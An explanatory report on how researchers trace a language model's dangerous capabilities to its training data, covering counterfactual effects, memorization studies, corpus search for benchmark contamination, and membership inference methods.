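# Tracing a Dangerous AI Capability to Its Training Data

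## What it means for a capability to come from training data

A large language model is a program that produces text. It acquires its abilities from its training corpus, which is the text, code and other data its developer trains it on. Some of those abilities are dangerous capabilities, meaning they could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by exploiting software flaws or developing a weapon. Tracing such a capability means working out which parts of the corpus produced it. This matters in practice to developers and governments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

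Some tests for dangerous capabilities ask a model hazardous questions and count the correct answers. The model may have repeated a correct answer from a page in the corpus that held both the question and its solution, or it may have combined what it had learned from textbooks. If there was such a page, the developer can delete it, and the correct answer is weak evidence about how the model would do on unpublished questions. If there was none, deleting single pages will achieve little, and the model can probably handle new questions as well. Because the answer looks the same in both cases, researchers need other ways to tell them apart. They have four main methods: searching the corpus; membership inference, which uses a model's behavior to judge whether a given text was in its corpus; influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example without retraining; and controlled pretraining,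 which compares otherwise identical models whose corpora differ only in chosen material.

### Stages of training and the range of origins

A capability can enter at any stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large and varied body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Mid-training usually continues this training on a smaller, selected dataset, such as worked problems. Post-training turns the model into a usable assistant. The developer shows it examples of good responses to instructions and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard, such as code that passes its tests.

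The possible sources of a model's answer range from very specific to very general. Suppose a test item asks a model to find the flaw in a piece of code. The training corpus may have contained a close copy, such as a published write-up of that flaw in the same code, or a semantic duplicate, such as a forum post that explains the flaw in other words. If the corpus contained neither and the model still finds the flaw, the model has generalized, perhaps by applying a procedure learned from write-ups of similar flaws in other programs, or by using general programming skill.

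These categories have no sharp boundaries. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from several partly overlapping versions of it. The output need not exactly match any single training text, yet few people would call it original.

### Presence, storage and dependence

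Someone who asks whether a model "got it from the training data" may be asking whether the text was in the corpus, whether the model stores that text, or whether the model would lack the capability if it hadn't been trained on the text. Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

Researchers usually test whether a model has stored a passage by giving it the start and checking whether it continues word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) examined this test in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete, deleted those passages from the corpus and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed as many as 40 percent of the deleted passages. When the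 team also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, the figure fell to about 1 percent. For every still-completed passage that the team looked up, the original corpus contained near-duplicates that the filter had missed. The passages that models could still complete after the strictest filter were mainly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. So a word-for-word completion does not prove that the exact text was in the corpus, although in these experiments it was a good sign that similar text was.

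A model can also fail to reproduce text that appears repeatedly in its training data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. One of their comparison groups consisted of sequences that occur more than five times in the corpus but that the finished model fails to reproduce. They also retested sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorized and could not confirm 10 to 20 percent of them. Small numerical differences in hardware and software were probably the cause, so whether a sequence counts as memorized may depend partly on the setup used to test it.

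A model may also complete a passage because the ending is common. After "The murder was committed by", the name "John Doe" is a likely continuation whether or not that sentence was in the training data. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) therefore call an ending *s* memorized after an opening *p* only if both the probability P(s | p) and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) are high. Here P(s) is the average probability of the same ending after many unrelated openings. In the largest Llama and OPT models they examined, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that the older criterion labels as memorized failed this test.

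### The counterfactual effect

Whether a capability depends on certain data is a question about a model that usually does not exist: the one the developer would have obtained without those data. Let A be the training procedure, D the corpus, G a group of texts within it, and M(f, t) the score of a model f on a task t. The counterfactual effect of G on t is

Effect(G, t) = E[M(A(D), t)] − E[M(A(D without G), t)].

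E stands for the average over repeated training runs, since two runs on the same data give slightly different models.

A closely related quantity concerns one text and the model's performance on that same text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined it as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), with x in S] − E[M(A(S), x), with x not in S],

where S is a random subset of the corpus. To estimate it they trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, every model on a random quarter of about two million documents. For each document they then compared the models that had seen it with those that had not, using the share of tokens predicted correctly as the score. An old press announcement in capital letters reached 0.65, so seeing it raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. Formulaic notices about stock options scored about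 0.04. The corpus was full of near-identical notices, and a model that had missed one had learned the wording from the others.

That low score matters for dangerous material. If a hazardous explanation appears on two hundred websites, deleting any one page changes almost nothing, so an investigator who tested each page separately would conclude that every page was harmless. Deleting all two hundred might remove the capability. The definition above therefore uses a group of texts, and the result depends heavily on how the investigator chooses that group.

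The other difficulty is the amount of compute that retraining takes. To check their less compute-intensive criterion against counterfactual memorization, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a 124-million-parameter model separately for each of 50 passages. The two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but the researchers consider such retraining impractical for production models.

### How a score divides

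A hypothetical example shows the uses and limits of counterfactual effects. A model trained on the full dataset scores 60 on a test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing would score 10. A second model, trained without close copies of the test items, scores 45. A third, trained without any material on the topic, scores 20.

Comparing the models in that order attributes 15 points to the close copies, 25 to the other material on the topic, and 10 above guessing to the rest of the corpus. Suppose a fourth model, trained with the close copies but without the other material on the topic, scores 50. In that case, removing the other material first lowers the score by only 10 points, and removing the copies afterwards lowers it by 30.

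| Source of the points | Close copies removed first | Other topical material removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Close copies | 15 | 30 |
| Other material on the topic | 25 | 10 |
| Rest of the corpus | 10 | 10 |
| Guessing | 10 | 10 |

Both columns add up to 60, and both are correct. Either the copies or the textbooks would be enough for many questions, so whichever is removed first seems dispensable. Averaging the results from the two orders gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, which credits the copies with 22.5 points, but this single figure hides the overlap. For a developer deciding what to filter, the useful number is the effect of removing exactly what the filter would remove, with everything else left in place.

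Data can also be complementary, so that neither part achieves much alone. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found a clear example across training stages. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems. One storyline was common, and another was either absent or rare and limited to the simplest, two-step problems. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on both storylines. The skill did not transfer to the rare storyline when it had made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, but at 1 percent it did, up to problems of twenty steps. An investigator who deleted that 1 percent would credit it with the whole gain, while one who skipped the reinforcement learning would presumably credit the reinforcement learning with much of the same gain. The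 experiment also shows that texts can matter a great deal to a capability without containing the answer to any hard test item.

### Recall and generalization in one answer

A model can combine recall and reasoning in a single answer, although the discussion so far has treated each correct answer as one or the other. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small models on tasks with a few deliberately false answers. One task was adding four-digit numbers, with 40,000 training sums, 5 percent of which were wrong. A false sum follows no rule, so a model can produce it only from memory, which let the team observe recall separately from calculation.

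Early in training, the model gave the *correct* totals for nearly all the falsified sums, although it had never seen those totals. It switched to the false totals only later, and even then it still did the calculation internally. The researchers read off the model's provisional answer at an intermediate layer and found the correct total for about half of the falsified sums and the false total for about a tenth. One layer later, the answer was almost always the false total.

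The other task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" A model must identify the mentor to work out the answer, but not to recite a memorized false one. Yet when the team erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model also got worse at recalling the false answers, though less so than at reasoning. The team also mapped the circuits involved, meaning the components and connections that suffice for a behavior. The circuit for generalization appeared to lie largely inside the circuit for memorization.

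These models had four or eight layers, were trained from scratch on artificial tasks, and answered without writing out any steps, so a frontier model may behave differently. Their memorized answers were also wrong. In a dangerous-capability test, the answers of interest are correct, and recall and reasoning are harder to separate because both lead to the same output. Still, the result counts against treating "memorized" as the opposite of "understood". Consistent with this, Eichin and colleagues found that in Pythia, much verbatim recall had formed by the time scores on a basic grammar test first levelled off.

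### Capability and tendency

A test score reflects what a model did, which may be less than it could have done. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that refuses a hazardous question scores zero on it but may still be able to answer it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do.

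*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capabilities and tendencies with different formulas. For a capability of level θ and a task of difficulty b, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a tendency of level θ, the chance of success is proportional to σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), which is high only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, a model can fail a task because it is too cautious or not cautious enough.

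If a model scores lower after some of its training data is removed, it may have lost the knowledge or become more likely to refuse. An experiment meant to explain a capability therefore has to hold the model's tendency to refuse fixed, for example by testing versions of the model that were not trained to refuse.

### Who can run which method

A developer has the corpus, the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the training code, so it can in principle use all four methods. The limit is cost, especially for controlled pretraining, where each comparison requires training another model.

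An outsider who has only the weights, such as someone who downloads an open-weight model, is in a weaker position. They can read exact probabilities, which helps with membership inference, and can compute influence estimates for texts they already have. But they cannot search a corpus that the developer has not released, or retrain the model without part of it. Auditors often face the same limit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that "white-box" access, which covers the weights and source code, typically leaves out the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) places data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which also includes documentation and the developer's internal test results.

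An outsider with only paid access sees little beyond the model's outputs, but can still do some membership inference. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method that gives the model the opening of a document, samples several continuations and measures how far they overlap with the real one. Safeguards on the public product interfere with capability testing, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that they can hide what a model is able to do. Most outside evaluators of leading models had roughly this level of access in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described third-party access as often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion.

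Outsiders can also study models whose training data is public, such as Pythia, or train small models of their own. Much of the evidence about where capabilities come from is based on such work. It establishes causes in those models, but applying the findings to a commercial system requires a further argument about scale and about data that only the developer can see.

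## Searching the training corpus for copies and paraphrases

The most direct way to learn whether a model could have copied an answer is to search its training corpus for that answer. This is hard because the corpus of a modern open model holds trillions of tokens, and the model may have learned the answer from a text worded differently from the test. Word-for-word search now works at that scale, but searching for paraphrases is slower and more error-prone.

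### Word-for-word matching

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest search splits a test item into all its n-grams and checks whether any of them occurs in the corpus. For example, this invented 18-word item contains six different runs of 13 words: "A baker has forty loaves and sells three fifths of them before noon; how many loaves are left?" The table shows how a search for 13-word matches would treat four possible training texts, ignoring punctuation.

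| Training text | Longest shared run | 13-word match? | Gives the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A baker has forty loaves and sells three fifths of them before noon; how many loaves are left? Answer: 16." | 18 words | Yes | Yes |
| "A baker has forty loaves and sells three fifths of them by noon; how many loaves are left? Answer: 16." | 11 words | No | Yes |
| "Of the 40 loaves a shop baked, 60 percent had gone by midday, which leaves 16." | 1 word | No | Yes |
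| "A baker has forty loaves and sells three fifths of them before noon. When does the shop close?" | 13 words | Yes | No |

The search misses the second text because its one changed word is in the stretch from "and" to "noon", which all six runs include. A search for 8-word matches would find this text, but it would also flag more texts that merely share a common phrase. It would still miss the paraphrase about the shop.

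Developers have settled on different lengths. As Liu and colleagues note, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4's tests, and Meta looked for 8 shared tokens when it checked Llama 3's. Another option is to measure how much of an item occurs in the corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, take all the 50-character strings in an item, starting one at each word, and compute

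η = (strings that occur in the corpus) / (all strings in the item).

They call an item clean if η is below 20 percent and dirty if η is at least 80 percent. Changing one word in a long item lowers η only slightly.

### Indexes for trillions of tokens

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search engines sort the corpus in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) does this with a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end. The string "aabaca" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The suffix array stores only their starting positions, counted from zero, in that order: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4.

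In the sorted list, all suffixes that begin the same way are next to each other. To count how often "a" occurs, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with "a" and counts the entries in that range, which gives four. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 halvings for a list of 1.4 trillion entries.

The index needs 7 bytes of storage per token. One large machine indexed a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, and counting a phrase of any length then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. In total, the team indexed 5 trillion tokens from four public corpora.

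Xu and colleagues reduced the storage needed by using the FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that is only 44 percent the size of the original text. They indexed 46 terabytes, including three crawls from early 2025 by Common Crawl, an organization that archives web pages. Searches are slower with this index, and counting the occurrences of a very long string in one of their corpora took 25 seconds.

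They then searched for the questions of 24 widely used benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text, 27.7 percent of the sampled items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, were dirty. A language model sorted the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. Of those in DCLM-baseline, 82.6 percent appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, 10.9 percent appeared without an answer, and 1 percent matched unrelated text. The share of unrelated matches was about 3 percent in two other corpora. False alarms are therefore rare with this method, and came mostly from very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?"

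Published questions also spread over time. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, no items were dirty in the two older corpora, but 0.89 percent were dirty in one early 2025 crawl and 2.01 percent in the next. Programming tests looked almost clean. The rate for MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python problems, never exceeded 1.4 percent. But the search only finds identical text, including capitalization, so the low rate doesn't rule out paraphrases.

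### From a model's answer to matching training text

An investigator can also begin with what the model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a public tool that links the answers of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, to the models' training data. For the largest of these models the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. It works in five steps:

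1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that occur word for word in the training data. For each position in the answer, it looks up the rest of the answer in the sorted index. That text as a whole is almost never there, but one of its two neighbors in the sorted order shares its longest opening, so one lookup per position is enough.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs. For each run it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in it, so that long runs with rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps about five runs for every 100 tokens of the answer.
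3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. But many of the documents are only loosely related to the answer. When a language model rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the top-ranked document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

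In one of the team's examples, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The tool found one line of the model's calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The model could have memorized that line, but the match does not suggest that the training data contained the solution to the whole problem.

It therefore matters where in an answer the matches fall. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little word-for-word overlap. Of the overlapping tokens, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the decision. A decision is presumably only a few words long, so few of its tokens could match. The figures are still some evidence that the model did not copy its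 decisions word for word.

Copied code is especially hard to trace because programmers often rename variables when they reuse it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many unrelated programs share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. An investigator who relied on it could mistake copied code for original work.

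### Search by meaning

Some tools extend exact search to find near matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) can match a passage even when words from the query have been replaced or removed, or others added. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. It builds variants of the query one word at a time and drops any that do not occur in the corpus, which keeps their number manageable. By its measure, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. Nearly all searches of a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 0.3 seconds, and they found benchmark questions that exact search had missed. The method would probably find the baker who sells loaves "by noon", but it would probably miss the paraphrase about the shop because it keeps the order of the words.

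To find a paraphrase that shares neither words nor structure, researchers compare whole passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a single vector, and passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The investigator embeds the corpus and the test items, retrieves the passages closest to each item, and has a person or a language model judge whether they really have the same content.

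The last step is necessary because close passages often share only a topic. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how often passages at different cosine similarities were duplicates of programming problems. Fewer than 1 percent were duplicates below a similarity of about 0.35. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but reached only 60 to 85 percent above 0.8. Any fixed cutoff would therefore either miss many duplicates or include many passages that are merely similar.

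### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues used this method on the corpus of Olmo 3, a later model in the same open family. They embedded all the data from the main post-training stages and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining and mid-training data, about 250 gigabytes altogether. They searched this data for duplicates of four benchmarks: MBPP; CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems; ZebraLogic, which has 1,000 logic puzzles; and the murder mysteries in MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. For the two programming benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the closest matches, and a second grading step checked the pairs it accepted.

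The paper has several versions with different figures. In the latest, 75.9 percent of CodeForces problems and all MBPP problems have at least one semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches. At least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic puzzles have an exact copy in the reinforcement learning data. An intermediate version, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), gave 70 percent for ZebraLogic. In the latest version's results section, that figure covers only puzzles on grids of four by four or larger. The team found no duplicates of MuSR.

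The Olmo developers had tried to remove test items from their data, but word-for-word filters would have missed most of these texts. A 13-gram filter would have removed 6.09 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10 percent of the MBPP duplicates. This helps explain why Xu and colleagues found little MBPP contamination in other corpora.

The significance of these shares depends on what counts as a duplicate. The team's final grading prompt accepts a pair if the training problem gives "significant algorithmic insight" for a major part of the test problem. This standard is looser than requiring the same content in different words. A CodeForces problem can meet it when the model has seen a useful trick but not the problem itself. Other pairs qualified because the training text contained a solution to a harder problem that included the test problem.

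The team compared the judge's labels with human ones on small samples, running the judge ten times on each pair. A test problem that is a special case of a training problem counts as a duplicate, but the judge missed such cases 30.4 percent of the time on CodeForces and 16.5 percent of the time on MBPP. It never labeled unrelated CodeForces problems as duplicates, but it did so for 4.5 percent of unrelated MBPP pairs. If errors were independent, that rate would give a 99 percent chance of at least one false duplicate among 100 unrelated passages, so the figure of 100 percent for MBPP is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that 90 percent of MBPP problems already had a duplicate when the team considered only the closest match, compared with about 28 percent for CodeForces.

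Olmo 3's scores on ZebraLogic offer some evidence about whether such copies matter. The model scored 18 percent after learning from example responses, 28.4 percent after learning from pairs of better and worse responses, and 32.9 percent after reinforcement learning. The copies were in the reinforcement learning data, so the team attributes the first rise to better reasoning and the second mainly to the copies. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning also trained the model on many other problems, and only a run without the copies could separate the two effects.

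### Training on duplicates

To measure the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which means they trained the finished model a little further. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained the model on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. For comparison, they also trained it on corpus texts that had high cosine similarity to the benchmark but were not duplicates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the half used in training and then for the unseen half. Ranges cover different ways of making the duplicates or choosing the similar texts.

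| Extra training | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Close texts that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

Training on half of the MuSR mysteries raised Olmo 3's scores just as much on the other half. The model had evidently learned how to solve this type of mystery rather than who was guilty in each one. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* calls this "shallow generalization" because scores on a different detective test did not rise. That comparison is weak, however, because Olmo 3 scores near chance on the other test. The training material also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The paper reports that reasoning from a better teacher model produced larger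 gains, so the improvement did not come from the puzzles alone.

Exact copies raised the MBPP score by 16.6 points on the copied problems but by only 2.4 points on the others, as one would expect if the model had mostly memorized solutions. Semantic duplicates, which included new solutions to the same problems, raised it by 8.7 points on the duplicated problems and 7.2 points on the others. They also raised the score on HumanEval, another Python test, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. Different versions of a problem seem to have taught the model a broader skill than exact copies did.

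Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles helped little, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score. About half of the supposedly unseen puzzles were already in the model's reinforcement learning data, so this part of the experiment is hard to interpret.

The team also tried to reproduce the rate at which duplicates occur naturally. Based on MBPP, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the *other* 125 mysteries than a model trained without duplicates. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

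Those gains may be larger than duplicates usually cause. The rate comes from a benchmark of very common beginner tasks, and applying it to every mystery at once meant that 5 percent of the training examples were murder mysteries. Olmo 3 showed no difference on the unseen mysteries after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse. The Qwen results were steadier and suggest that keeping some questions secret does not fully protect a test, since paraphrases of the published questions can raise scores on the secret ones too. In a test of a dangerous capability, that rise could reflect a real but narrow ability to handle questions of that kind.

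### Corpus frequency and performance

A different approach is to ask whether a model does better on things that its corpus mentions more often. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, did this for Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, whose pretraining corpus is the Pile. They first checked that the Pile did not share long n-grams with the tests. They then paired phrases from each question with related phrases from its answer. If x is a phrase from the question and y the related phrase from the answer, the corpus suggests the probability

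P(y | x) = (documents that contain both x and y) / (occurrences of x).

The team compared this probability with the one the model gave to y. They measured memorization as the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities. The correlation is 1 if the phrase pairs are in the same order in both sets, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

Performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual trivia, looked most like recall. The correlation exceeded 0.35 for the phrase length that worked best, and it rose as the models grew. For MMLU's knowledge questions, the correlation exceeded 0.25 but fell in larger models, even though their scores improved. It was weaker for MMLU's reasoning questions. Translation and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, showed no statistically significant correlation. When translating, larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile.

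The math result is weak evidence about capable models, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems. Once models were large enough, scores on all four tests rose with the number of relevant phrase pairs, but this correlation doesn't establish a cause, because facts that appear often in a corpus may be easier for other reasons. To get closer to causes, Wang and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much a small sample of pretraining documents had affected the answers. The estimated effect was again largest for TriviaQA and smallest for translation.

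A hazard test made up of factual questions would presumably behave more like TriviaQA, and one that requires multi-step problem solving more like GSM8K. But nobody can tell from a test's name which kind of question it contains, and a single test can contain both, as MMLU did.

### What a search leaves open

A match shows that a text was in the corpus, but not that it affected the model. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of an answer. Search is more useful for narrowing billions of documents to a short list of candidates. An investigator can then rank those candidates with influence functions or, if the budget allows, train a model without them. The fine-tuning experiments on Olmo 3 are a cheaper substitute for retraining, although adding duplicates to a finished model is not the same as removing them from its original training data.

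A search that finds no match is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how thorough the search was. Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. A random sample of that size would have a 1 percent chance of including a test item's only duplicate, and a 63 percent chance of including at least one of 100 duplicates. Their conclusion that the corpus held no duplicates of MuSR is therefore well supported for the post-training data but much less so for the pretraining data.

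Investigators can measure how much a search misses by planting paraphrases in the corpus and counting how many the search finds. They can also search more text for the same money by using smaller models. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller open models to imitate their judge. On test pairs, these models found 84 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 89 percent of the MBPP duplicates that the judge had labeled, and about 97 percent of the pairs they flagged were duplicates by the same labels. These rates measure agreement with the judge, which had missed some duplicates.

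In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, models still completed many passages word for word after the team had deleted the exact copies from the training data. An investigator who searched that corpus for the full passages would have found nothing and might have concluded that the model composed them. The team found near-duplicates by searching for approximate matches that differed by fewer than 20 edits. Investigators should run such a search whenever an exact search finds nothing. It also helps to give the same opening to a model trained on different data. GPT-2 XL, an older model, completed a larger share of the passages that survived the strictest filtering, which suggests that those passages were simply predictable.

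Outsiders can't search the training corpus of most commercial models. As a partial substitute, they can search public web crawls, which many developers draw on. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would take one machine 1,200 days, or 1,500 machines less than a day. A developer may well have trained on a hazardous answer that appears in a crawl, but may also have filtered it out. The developer could also have found an answer that isn't in the crawl in licensed books, private code or text written by another model. It would be better for the developer to run the search for an evaluator. The evaluator would need to know which method the developer used, because a search for matching 13-grams would have missed nearly all the duplicates of MBPP. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers publish measures of overlap other than shared n-grams.

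Even when the corpus is open, a search may find no source for an ability the model learned through reinforcement learning. The prompts are ordinary text that can be searched, which is how the copies of ZebraLogic were found. But the model learns from its own attempts at those prompts, and it may find a successful method that no document describes. A developer could save the rewarded attempts and index them like other training text. Testing the model before and after each stage of training, as with Olmo 3 on ZebraLogic, also shows at which stage an ability appeared, even when no search can find its source.

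## Inferring from the model whether a text was in its training data

Someone who cannot search a training corpus can still look for traces of a text in the model's behavior. Membership inference relies on the fact that language models tend to give higher probability to text they trained on. Texts in the corpus are called members, and all others are called non-members. Researchers call the methods "attacks" because the field began with privacy concerns. For example, learning that a clinical model trained on a patient's record reveals something about the patient.

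### The scores and their error rates

A membership attack is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on a text x. The investigator computes a score for x and rejects the null hypothesis if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁).

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A low loss is evidence that the text was in the training data. But a standard legal disclaimer has a low loss in almost any model, so several attacks try to correct for how predictable the text is. *Fast-MIA* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2025) describes two of them. The zlib score compares the loss with the compressed size of the text, since repetitive text compresses well. Min-K% averages log p over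 only the K percent of tokens with the lowest probability. With K = 20, a 50-token passage contributes its ten least likely tokens, which might be names and figures. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few very unlikely words, while a text from the corpus contains fewer.

The likelihood-ratio attack corrects for predictability more directly, by training other models. The investigator trains many reference models, some with x in their data and some without, and records the score s that each gives to x. The test statistic is

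Λ(x) = P(s | trained with x) / P(s | trained without x),

where s is now the score from the model under investigation. If the investigator knew both distributions exactly, no other test based on s could catch more members at the same rate of false alarms. A cheaper "offline" version uses only models trained without x. With a single reference model, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, point out, this amounts to subtracting one model's log-likelihood from the other's.

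Suppose a passage has a loss of 2.10 in the suspect model and an average loss of 2.20 in the reference models, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The suspect model's loss is 2.5 standard deviations below the reference average, which is evidence of membership. A disclaimer with a loss of 1.20 in every model provides no such evidence, although its loss is much lower.

Two rates describe how well an attack works at a given threshold:

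- True positive rate = members flagged / all members
- False positive rate = non-members flagged / all non-members

Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both the true positive rate, the share of members flagged, and the false positive rate, the share of non-members flagged. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a stronger score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of that area comes from thresholds that would falsely flag more non-members than any auditor could accept, so researchers also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1 percent.

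### Early successes and what explained them

In 2023 Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced Min-K% together with a benchmark called WikiMIA. Its members are Wikipedia texts from before 2017, which most models of the time had probably trained on. Its non-members are texts from after the start of 2023, which those models could not have seen. Attacks did well on it, and later ones did better. Takahashi and Ishihara ran several on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using passages of 32 words:

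| Attack | AUC | True positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69 | 18% |
| Min-K% (K = 20) | 0.69 | 22% |
| ReCaLL, which puts unrelated non-member text before the passage and measures the change in likelihood | 0.91 | 50% |
| Con-ReCall, which does the same with both member and non-member text | 0.97 | 78% |

In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tested attacks on Pythia models without relying on dates to separate members from non-members. They took members from the training part of the Pile and non-members from the part its creators had held out. Most attacks dropped to roughly chance. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) puts the typical AUC at about 0.5, although attacks still worked on some kinds of text, notably code from GitHub.

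Debeshee Das and colleagues then found a likely reason for the gap. They trained a simple classifier to sort WikiMIA's texts by the words they contained, with no access to a language model. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the classifier identified 94.7 percent of members at a 5 percent false positive rate, far more than the best attack then published for WikiMIA. Articles from 2023 mention different events and use different words from articles written before 2017. An attack can therefore score well on WikiMIA by detecting the age of a text, even if the model retains no trace of it.

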